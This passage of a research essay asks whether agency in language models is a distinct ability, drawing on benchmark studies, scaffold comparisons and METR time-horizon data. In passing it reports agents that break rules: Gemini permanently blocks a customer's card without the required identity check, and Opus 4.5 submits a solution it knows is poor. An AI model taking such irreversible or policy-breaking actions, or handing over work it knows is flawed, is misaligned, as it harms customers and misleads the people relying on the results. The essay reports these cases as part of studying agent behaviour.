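Progress over time also makes the correlations hard to interpret. Among children aged 3 to 12, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Suppose two benchmark scores are *x* = *t* + *e*₁ and *y* = *t* + *e*₂, where *t* depends only on when the model came out, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are unrelated strengths. If *t* has variance *V* and each *e* has variance *W*, the correlation is *V* / (*V* + *W*). When the models span many years, *V* might be four times *W*, which gives a correlation of 0.8 between two abilities related only through release date. Among models released within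 a few months of each other, *V* might be a quarter of *W*, and the correlation falls to 0.2.

Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. Its data for METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The component analysis may also have made the scores look more uniform than they are, because many models had not taken many of the tests and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

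### Predicting an agent's score from short questions

A stricter test compares models of about the same age. Two studies from 2026 did this, and at first sight they disagree.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap substitute for agent benchmarks, which can cost thousands of dollars to run. They used 14 models from 2025 and early 2026 and four agent benchmarks. One benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools, and the other three involve fixing or testing software. The researchers also had the models' answers to about 44,000 short questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, they picked 100 of these questions, partly by how closely success on a question tracked the models' agent scores. They then used a regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers to those 100 questions. To test the method, they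 left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's score.

The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points, ranging from 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.8 on GAIA. Given two models, the method picked the better agent 84 percent of the time.

Whether an error of 3.8 points is small depends on how much the models' scores differ. If they all scored between 70 and 74, guessing 72 every time would do better. Song and colleagues do not report the error of such a guess, but one of their comparisons gives a good estimate. It uses Lasso, a method that penalises a regression for every question it uses. With the heaviest penalty they tried, the regression should use almost none of the questions and predict the average score. Its error was 7.5 points, so the 100 questions roughly halved the error.

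Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, studied 15 models acting as customer service agents for a simulated bank. The agents had to check customers' identities, follow the bank's policies and use its software. For each model, the researchers collected seven scores from ordinary benchmarks, covering abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and following instructions about format. They also had an AI system read the records of 1,451 banking runs and mark seven aspects of the agent's conduct:

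- understanding the goal
- keeping track of the situation
- planning
- choosing actions
- monitoring progress
- recovering from errors
- knowing when to stop.

They then tried to predict each model's average reward, the score that the simulation gives for completing tasks. They left out a whole family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and measured success with *Q*²:

*Q*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average of the other models).

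A *Q*² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than guessing the average. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40. Guessing the average of 30 for each model gives squared errors that add up to 200. If a method predicts 25, 30 and 35, its squared errors add up to 50, so *Q*² is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75.

| Basis for predicting the banking reward | Average error (points out of 100) | *Q*² |
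|---|---|---|
| Average of the other models | 8.5 | 0 |
| Seven ordinary benchmark scores | 6.9 | 0.38 |
| Seven marks for conduct | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.73 |

The 0.70 shows that the marks for conduct describe the runs well. It does not show that agency is a separate ability, or that ordinary tests miss most of what makes a good agent, because the marks and the reward come from the same runs. An agent that blocks the wrong bank card loses marks for choosing actions and probably loses the reward too. The ordinary benchmarks were used to predict behaviour on a different occasion, so comparing their 0.38 with the 0.70 is unfair. The AI marker was not given the reward, but its instructions refer to "outcome anchors", which may have given it some information about how a task should end.

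The 0.38 is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues looked at results for the same 15 models before choosing the setting that controls how much weight the regression gives the scores. When they instead chose it without using the model family they had left out, the error from ordinary benchmarks rose to 7.8 points, barely better than guessing the average, while the error from the conduct marks stayed at 4.8. But fitting seven weights to a dozen or so models is a poor way to find out how well the benchmarks can predict, so general ability may matter more than either result suggests.

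### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' use of different measures. Song and colleagues do not give a *Q*², but the average correlation between their predicted and actual scores was 0.74, and its square, 0.55, is roughly the highest *Q*² these predictions could have. For SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.61, which squares to 0.37. The gap between the studies is therefore smaller than "under 4 points" and "0.38" suggest.

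Song and colleagues also set themselves an easier problem. They could choose the 100 most useful questions from a pool of 44,000, which included questions about planning, debugging and calling software tools, all close to what agents do. Guo and colleagues used the same seven scores throughout. Song and colleagues left out only one model at a time, so a close relative often stayed in the data. For example, they kept Claude Opus 4.5 when predicting Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Guo and colleagues removed every Claude model before predicting any of them. If companies differ in how much they train their models to act, a method can allow for this only if its data include other models from the same company.

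The tasks may matter too. Three of Song and colleagues' four benchmarks are about software, as are many of their short questions. The banking tasks depend more on following a policy while a customer asks for something else.

Fourteen models are too few for the chosen questions to show what agency consists of. With 13 models to learn from, about one question in a thousand would have a correlation of 0.8 or more with the agent scores by luck alone, or more than 40 questions in a pool of this size. Of the 100 questions chosen for SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text, 63 came from two tests of image understanding. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions were the best at separating the leading models. If so, the method works mainly by identifying the models that are strong overall, which is evidence for a general factor.

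### Gaps that persist

Guo and colleagues' most useful result may be the gap between each model's overall mark for conduct and the mark predicted from the ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.7 points below its prediction. Claude Fable 5 scored 8.0 points above, Claude Opus 5 was 6.3 above and Claude Sonnet 5 was 5.5 above. Burnham had found the same pattern in older Claude models on different tests, which makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of the banking tasks.

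To check that the gaps were not noise, the researchers divided the tasks into two sets and calculated the gaps separately for each. Models with large gaps in one set tended to have large gaps in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (though with 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.30). This check also helps with the problem of shared runs, because the two sets had no runs in common. Something about these models affects how they act that the seven benchmarks do not measure.

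The gaps for monitoring progress were very stable from one set of tasks to the other (a correlation of 0.80), and those for knowing when to stop were fairly stable (0.65). For recovering from errors the correlation was close to zero, perhaps because an agent can only recover if it has first made a mistake. Ordinary benchmarks predicted recovery and stopping worst, with a *Q*² of 0.18 and 0.15, compared with 0.44 for choosing actions. The low figure for recovery could be noise, since those gaps were not stable, but the low figure for stopping is less likely to be. This gives some support to the view that agency has parts, since a generally capable model can apparently still be poor at judging when a task is finished.

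Abilities usually rise together, but models that were better at following instructions about the format of an answer scored lower on all seven aspects of conduct, especially recovery (a correlation of −0.75). Two Claude models accounted for much of this exception. Without Anthropic's models, the correlation with recovery weakened to −0.42, which could easily be chance in such a small group.

The researchers also restarted three models from identical points in the middle of 18 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a bank rule at six of these points, GLM-5.2 at three and Claude Fable 5 at one. In one task, a customer reported a stolen card, and on every attempt Gemini permanently blocked it without the required identity check. Telling it to identify the relevant requirements before acting made no difference. This resembles goal neglect, but nobody asked Gemini to state the rule, so it may have misread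 the policy.

### How much of their ability models use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the gap between ability and action more directly. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model can be fully goal-directed if it does its best, and a strong one can fall short. The formula is

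GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result it would get if it used its abilities fully.

The difficult part is estimating *R*\*. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by dividing a task into steps and testing each step alone. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful model would measure several times and take the average. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated how tall the towers would be if the model measured as well as it had in the separate test.

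For example, if the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall, a tower of two chosen at random averages 16 centimetres. If the model measures well enough to average 17.8 but its towers average 16.9, its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

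The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks and on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. That order had little to do with how well they did the separate steps. GPT-4o, for instance, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement and cope with distractions. This counts against Duncan's view, which predicts that more capable models should also be better at coordinating the steps of a task. But only eight models were tested, and some of the steps were too easy to show how much better the best models were.

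The gap between *R* and *R*\* is the nearest thing to a measurement of an agency overhang, since it is ability that a model has and does not use. This interpretation depends on models trying harder on a short task than on a long one, and on their knowing how the steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always knew how the steps fit together, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The gap could also exist because developers had trained the models to be brief and finish promptly, in which case measuring only once was a habit rather than an inability. The results come from a single toy environment and leave out reasoning models, which train on long chains of thought and now do most agent work.

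### Strong memory and weak control

Psychologists' tests of executive function seem to show a clearer split. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave several of these tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All six models could repeat a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. But the models did badly on two tests of control.

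One task was card sorting, on which healthy adults get about 77 percent right. With instructions like those given to people, the six models got between 12 and 32 percent. The other was the flanker task, in which the models had to respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side. When the other letters called for a different response, the models were right 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with at least 93 percent for people.

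A version of one model that had learned to reason in writing scored 91 percent on the flanker task, up from 47 percent, but did not improve at card sorting. Its reasoning often went on for thousands of words without reaching an answer, or referred to cards that were not there.

Other results suggest that this weakness is not a fixed feature of language models. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave a 64-card version of the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the best models available. The score was the number of times a model found a rule and applied it correctly to ten cards in a row. When they had to answer at once, the three models averaged less than one. When they read descriptions of the cards and could reason in writing before answering, they averaged 4.6 to 5.0, compared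 with 4.7 for healthy people. When they reasoned about pictures of the cards instead, Claude averaged 4.8 but the other two averaged only 2.5 and 2.9. Written reasoning made the same difference when the researchers disguised the test as a game about alien planets, so the models were probably not relying on descriptions of the original test.

The models could therefore switch rules, but only if they wrote down their reasoning. Frontal patients are different, because they may state the correct rule and still sort by the old one. It is also unclear whether the smaller models made the patients' characteristic mistake of persisting with an old rule. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* reports that they did so on at most 10 percent of cards, about as often as healthy people. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same six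 models, put the figure at 31 to 50 percent. These two versions of the test disagree too much for either to be a good basis for diagnosing a model with a frontal deficit.

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on planning in a form closer to their actual work. The models had to plan the solution to a maths problem and, separately, choose the next step in a solution already under way. GPT-5.2 scored 85 for whole plans and 41 for next steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84 and 49. Kuang and colleagues conclude that models can plan in advance but struggle to adapt a plan as they go. Even the commercial models were right less than 65 percent of the time when judging whether a worked solution was correct, which fits the trouble agents have with monitoring.

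The two planning scores are not comparable, though. Another AI model graded the whole plans, while a next step earned marks for matching one reference answer, and a problem often has several good next steps. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 44 for whole plans but beat GPT-5.2 on next steps with 46. This is a double dissociation by Shallice's standard, but a simpler explanation is that the next-step score is a poor measure of planning.

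### Disabling parts of a model

All this evidence comes from comparing models with each other, and abilities that are correlated across models may still be separate within each one. Researchers can study this much better in a language model than in a patient, because they can disable exactly the parts they choose, test the model, and then restore it.

Language is the ability researchers have isolated best. In a 2025 paper, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave 18 models sentences and lists of meaningless words, and picked out the small fraction of artificial neurons that responded most strongly to the sentences. Disabling these neurons severely damaged the models' performance on language tests, while disabling the same number at random did not. The researchers then compared responses to hard and easy problems,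 as neuroscientists do to find the multiple-demand network, and found neurons specialised in reasoning in some models but not in others. This suggests that a network can learn to use language without developing a separate part for solving hard problems. It also fits the finding that the circuits for grammar and for other tasks overlap little but do not form two neat systems.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku write the second line of a rhyming couplet and found that it had chosen a rhyme, "rabbit", before it began the line. When they suppressed the internal representation of that word, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in a different rhyme. The suppression removed one plan, but the model could still make another. To produce the equivalent of frontal lobe damage, they would have had to find something whose loss stopped the model from planning any line but left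 it able to write and to explain what a rhyme is.

Goals are harder to study in this way because they have to last. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has a language model find its way across a grid and uses probes to look for its goal and plans. A probe is a small program trained to read a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity. Probes can show whether a model represents its position and planned moves but, like recordings from mouse brains, they cannot show that its behaviour depends on this information.

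None of these three experiments isolates goal maintenance. To do so, researchers would need to disable a small part of a model and find that the model abandoned long tasks but could still state the goal when asked and solve short problems as well as before. Disabling other parts of the same size should not have this effect. Ideally, disabling a different part would impair performance on short problems without reducing persistence. Plaut's reading network showed that even this result would not prove that the two were separate systems.

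Language models may have no separate part that maintains goals. A scaffold sends the goal to the model again at every step, so the model can reread it instead of remembering it. Goal maintenance would then depend on the written record and on the model's tendency to consult it. The closest equivalent to a frontal lesion would be stopping the model from attending to the text that contains its instructions.

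## What happened when developers added agency to language models

A scaffold that repeatedly sends a model its goal does one of the frontal lobe's jobs from outside the model. AutoGPT was the first such scaffold to become famous. The programmer Toran Bruce Richards released it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it did not change GPT-4's weights. If GPT-4 had lacked only a way to stay on task, AutoGPT should have made it a competent agent.

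### AutoGPT's loop

The user gave the program a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT then repeated four steps:

1. It wrote a prompt containing the role, the goals, a list of commands the model could use, some stored notes and as much of the recent history as would fit.
2. GPT-4 replied in a fixed format with its thoughts, a short plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as a web search.
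3. AutoGPT ran the command, after asking the user's permission unless the user had switched this off.
4. It added the result to the history and saved a copy, so that it could later retrieve whichever notes most resembled the current situation.

The usual version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments) at once, and one long web page could fill that. Suppose a user wants the prices of ten electric bicycles. AutoGPT searches the web, opens a page and gets a summary that leaves out the prices, so it searches again. A dozen steps later, the first searches have dropped out of the prompt, so AutoGPT is likely to repeat them.

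The stored notes helped little because a search for similar notes tends to return more of the same. GPT-4 wrote its self-criticism before the command ran, so the criticism could not reflect the result. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 mainly to continue text and answer questions, with few long records of its own failed actions, so it may have continued a page of repeated searches with another search.

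Mialon and colleagues tested AutoGPT when they introduced the GAIA benchmark in November 2023. On questions of medium difficulty, it got 0.4 percent right, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-4 without any tools and 92 percent for people. Both AI scores are too low for the difference between them to mean much, but AutoGPT's loop clearly had not unlocked a large hidden ability.

AutoGPT may have failed because it was a bad scaffold, in which case a better one should have made GPT-4 a good agent. Or it may have failed because GPT-4 couldn't use the opportunities that a scaffold gave it. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by changing the scaffold while keeping the model the same, and then doing the reverse.

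### Better scaffolds for the same model

By 2026 the best-known scaffolds for programming were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies had designed around their own models. In February, METR compared them with two general scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, which is even simpler than AutoGPT, the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

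METR had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and of GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran the same tasks with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To see whether the differences could be chance, it recalculated the horizons many times from random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its horizon.

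These two products may do better in normal use, where a person checks on them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In another run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Following a plan too closely is nearly the opposite of AutoGPT's problem, which was that it kept losing its place. On the several-functions view, agents should fail in new ways once developers fix an old weakness. This run fits that view, but it is only one example.

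In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Vats and Golev ran two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For each model, the pass rates of any two scaffolds differed by no more than 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and most of the differences could have been chance. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. The scaffold also affected how agents failed much more than how often. Each scaffold had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. Agents in one scaffold mostly made reasoning errors, while agents in another tended to sit idle until time ran out.

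The scaffold mattered much more on a benchmark called CORE-Bench than in these results. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. A team at Princeton University runs the benchmark as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In late 2025 the team published a score of 42 percent for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, a scaffold it had built for the benchmark. About a week later Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team that the same model did far better with Claude Code as the scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports the team's own check of his results.

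| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score from 42 to 78 percent, and correcting the grading raised it to the often-quoted 95. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's loss of nine points is only four tasks and could be luck. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is too many to attribute to luck. Its run was also cheaper in Claude Code, costing $87 compared with more than $150 in CORE-Agent, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

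The Princeton team was unsure why the gain was so large. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. METR's result favours the second explanation. Opus 4.5 did as well in the bare ReAct loop as in Claude Code, so it didn't generally need Anthropic's scaffold. The 36 points may therefore measure how much CORE-Agent lowered the model's score. METR's tasks were different, however, so only running ReAct on CORE-Bench would settle the question.

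The formula for time horizons gives a rough idea of how large these effects are. If β is 1, the odds of success at a given task are proportional to the horizon. Going from 42 to 78 percent multiplies the odds by 4.9, which is equivalent to making the horizon 4.9 times as long. Horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate new models take about eight months to make the same gain. An 8-point gain, from 46 to 54 percent, corresponds to less than two months of progress. A good scaffold can therefore matter a great deal, but even the CORE-Bench result is small compared with the progress in models since 2023.

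Gundlach, Brown and colleagues consider scaffolds more important. They analysed HAL's results for 18 models on benchmarks covering software, web browsing and science. HAL had run most of these benchmarks with both a general scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Most specialised scaffolds also raised accuracy, but on GAIA the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. After allowing for the benchmark and the cost of the run, differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models did.

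This last finding depends heavily on which models and scaffolds HAL included. Most of the models came out within about a year of one another, so they differed much less than GPT-4 does from the models of 2026. Adjusting for cost also removes some of the advantage of better models, which tend to be more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that all their comparisons are with one general scaffold, which requires the model to write Python code for every action. Their data cannot show whether scaffolds have improved over time or how much better they could get.

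In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, having predicted that scaffolds would matter less as models improved because a capable model should need less help. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that could ask for revisions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the right scaffold, with its best and worst results 28 points apart. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points.

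The 28 points are probably an overestimate of what planning and rating contributed. The figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The ReAct loop also had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so the comparison is partly between tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have done some of the planning without a scaffold. Still, the more elaborate scaffolds recovered from mistakes more often on the harder questions, so a scaffold can apparently provide some monitoring. The study is also good evidence that scaffold effects don't necessarily disappear as models improve.

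These studies show that a scaffold can add some agency to an unchanged model, but how much it adds depends on the model. This dependence fits poorly with what Tian and colleagues want, a separate executive layer that keeps working when developers swap the model underneath it. It fits the distributed view better, because on that view a new part helps only as far as the rest of the system can work with it.

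### Training models to act

The reverse comparison keeps the scaffold roughly the same and changes the model. Kwa and colleagues tested the original GPT-4 in the same scaffold as most of the later models in their study, and its time horizon was about five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reached about an hour. Even with a better scaffold than AutoGPT, GPT-4 could not do long tasks. Longer context windows helped the newer models, but developers had also begun training models on the kind of work agents do.

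*LIMI: Less is More for Agency*, which Yang Xiao and colleagues published in September 2025, looks like strong evidence that training brings out abilities a model already has rather than teaching it new ones. They collected 78 examples of complete software and research projects, each showing how an agent planned, used tools, reacted to the results and worked with a person. The average example was more than 40,000 tokens long. They trained GLM-4.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to imitate these examples. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of similar projects, rose from 45 to 73.5 percent. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score only to 48 percent.

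Xiao and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a few well-chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data. But Z.ai had already used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5 to browse the web and fix software, so the 78 examples built on much more training of the same kind. Xiao's group also designed the benchmark, and its tasks resemble the examples. On a set of other groups' benchmarks, the gain was about 14 points rather than 28. The result shows that a model can have a good deal of unused skill as an agent, which a small amount of training can bring out. To show that 78 examples are enough to create that skill, researchers would have to start with a model that had never learned to act as an agent.

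Constantin Venhoff and colleagues studied the question from inside the network in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). A base model has been through pretraining only, whereas a reasoning model has also learned to think at length before it answers. Venhoff's group sorted the sentences in reasoning models' thoughts into types, such as checking a result or trying another approach. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made it write sentences like that. (Boddy and Joseph's agency sliders would work in a similar way.)

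The researchers then steered the base model as it worked on maths problems. At each point, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to judge which type of thought should come next, and pushed the base model in the matching direction. In the best case, this closed 91 percent of the gap between the two models' scores. The researchers changed none of the base model's weights and steered only 12 percent of the tokens.

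The base model could evidently check its work, but it did not do so at the right times. Steering it is the closest parallel in AI to the supervisor that Norman and Shallice proposed, which carries out no routines itself and only makes some of them more active at the right moment. The experiment is good evidence that some control can be added to a finished model. However, the timing came from a second language model that had already gone through the expensive training, and learning when to check may take as much training as learning how. Maths problems are also short and have a fixed goal, so the experiment does not show that steering could keep an agent working sensibly for a day.

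Developers have relied on large amounts of reinforcement learning. They rarely publish figures, but xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing power for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 tasks for training agents, and says that all the training after pretraining cost more than a tenth as much as pretraining. These figures are about a year old or more, and current ones are probably higher.

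Training on this scale doesn't prove that developers had to build agency from nothing, because they might be making an existing skill more reliable. Reinforcement learning falls between adding one missing part and rebuilding the whole model, since it alters a finished model without replacing it. In that limited sense, developers have added agency to language models, at considerable cost and mainly by changing the models rather than attaching something to them.

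### The record of time horizons

If agency had arrived all at once, time horizons should show it. The table gives some of METR's measurements.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | A second or two |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
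| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public model, on new and harder tasks | November 2026 | 27 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, and combining the new results with the old ones for early models gave the same long-run figure, 196 days. But *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the update, calculated that horizons had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, which makes them ten times as long each year.

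The post attributed the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which was still a small part of the total cost of training, so companies could increase it very quickly. It predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning became a large part of that cost, returning to the seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027. This had not happened by November 2026, when METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

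The pace is more certain than the individual figures. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the original paper's authors wrote for METR that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The uncertainty grew as models finished nearly all the tasks, because few were left that could distinguish one model from another. By May 2026 METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

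For this reason, the last two rows of the table do not form a single series. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the best model to nearly 70 hours by November, not 27. Either the February figure was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. The difference matters when judging forecasts. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. When METR, where she now works, published its estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure is very close to her original guess.

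Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that other plausible errors could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time the same.

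The time horizon scale could also make steady progress look like a spurt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. The best models passed through this range between 2023 and late 2024, so some of the acceleration in 2024 may come from the scale. But the scale cannot explain why growth stayed fast after early 2025, when horizons were already around an hour.

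#### A step or a faster climb?

A step would mean that one or two new models had far longer horizons than their predecessors, and then growth returned to its old rate. The largest recent jump in the table is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the horizon grew by a factor of 2.5 in about 2.5 months. At the faster growth rate, one would expect a factor of 1.6. The uncertainty in both figures is much larger than this difference, since the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

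One commenter on the blog post saw something like a step in a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. This horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and then return to its earlier rate of growth after OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. But the author who warned about error bars explains that METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80 percent horizon is not a fully independent measurement. Even if the commenter is right, the rise was spread over many months and several models.

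The overall record therefore looks like a faster climb. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons are about 11 times as long as they would have been at the slower rate. That gain is large, and reinforcement learning plausibly caused much of it, but it built up over many releases from several companies.

Progress on other tests sped up at about the same time. According to the blog post, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This is roughly what Duncan's view predicts, because agents improved along with general ability. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers were training models for both reasoning and acting during the same months, and some of the index's benchmarks test agents.

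METR runs each task six times, which helps show what holds agents back. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had the same result all six times. GPT-5's failures were therefore mostly due to something about the task rather than random lapses. It may have lacked a skill the task required or overlooked the same requirement every time.

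These figures come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Horizons for ordinary work may therefore be shorter and grow more slowly than those for the software tasks.

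### How the predictions turned out

In 2023, Ladish feared that agency might arrive within weeks or months, through a single training run or a better scaffold. Nothing in the record since then is that abrupt. Models took more than three and a half years to go from GPT-4's horizon of five minutes to one of about 27 hours, and they improved on short tasks over the same period. This doesn't show that he was wrong to worry, because he described a danger without giving its probability.

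Ladish was right that a developer's tests can miss what a model will do in someone else's scaffold. The Princeton team tested Opus 4.5 carefully and published a score of 42 percent, and about a week later Carlini showed that the model could score 78 percent. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous ability, the first result would have been falsely reassuring. Ladish also allowed that agency could come from training, and most of it seems to have come from there.

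Herd was right that developers could fix agents' tendency to go in circles without replacing language models. Several of his remedies are now routine. For example, Claude Code and Codex both tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, which serves much the same purpose as restating its goal.

But he expected better memory and self-checking to produce a discontinuity, and they have not. Claude Code and Codex are far better funded than the scaffolds of 2023, yet neither clearly beat METR's general scaffolds. After three years of well-funded attempts, it is more reasonable to conclude that the overhang scaffolds could release was small, at least in software, than that it is still untouched. His 2025 view that reinforcement learning was supplying much of the missing executive function for tasks with checkable answers has held up much better.

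Ruthenis has the worst record on the main question. In early 2025, when he saw no progress in models' ability to stay on target, the best models could do tasks of about an hour. The best models now do tasks of about a day, and Bai and colleagues' coding agents rarely lost track of their goal. Ruthenis also predicted that training on longer and longer tasks would stop working beyond some length, but developers of coding agents have not yet reached any such length.

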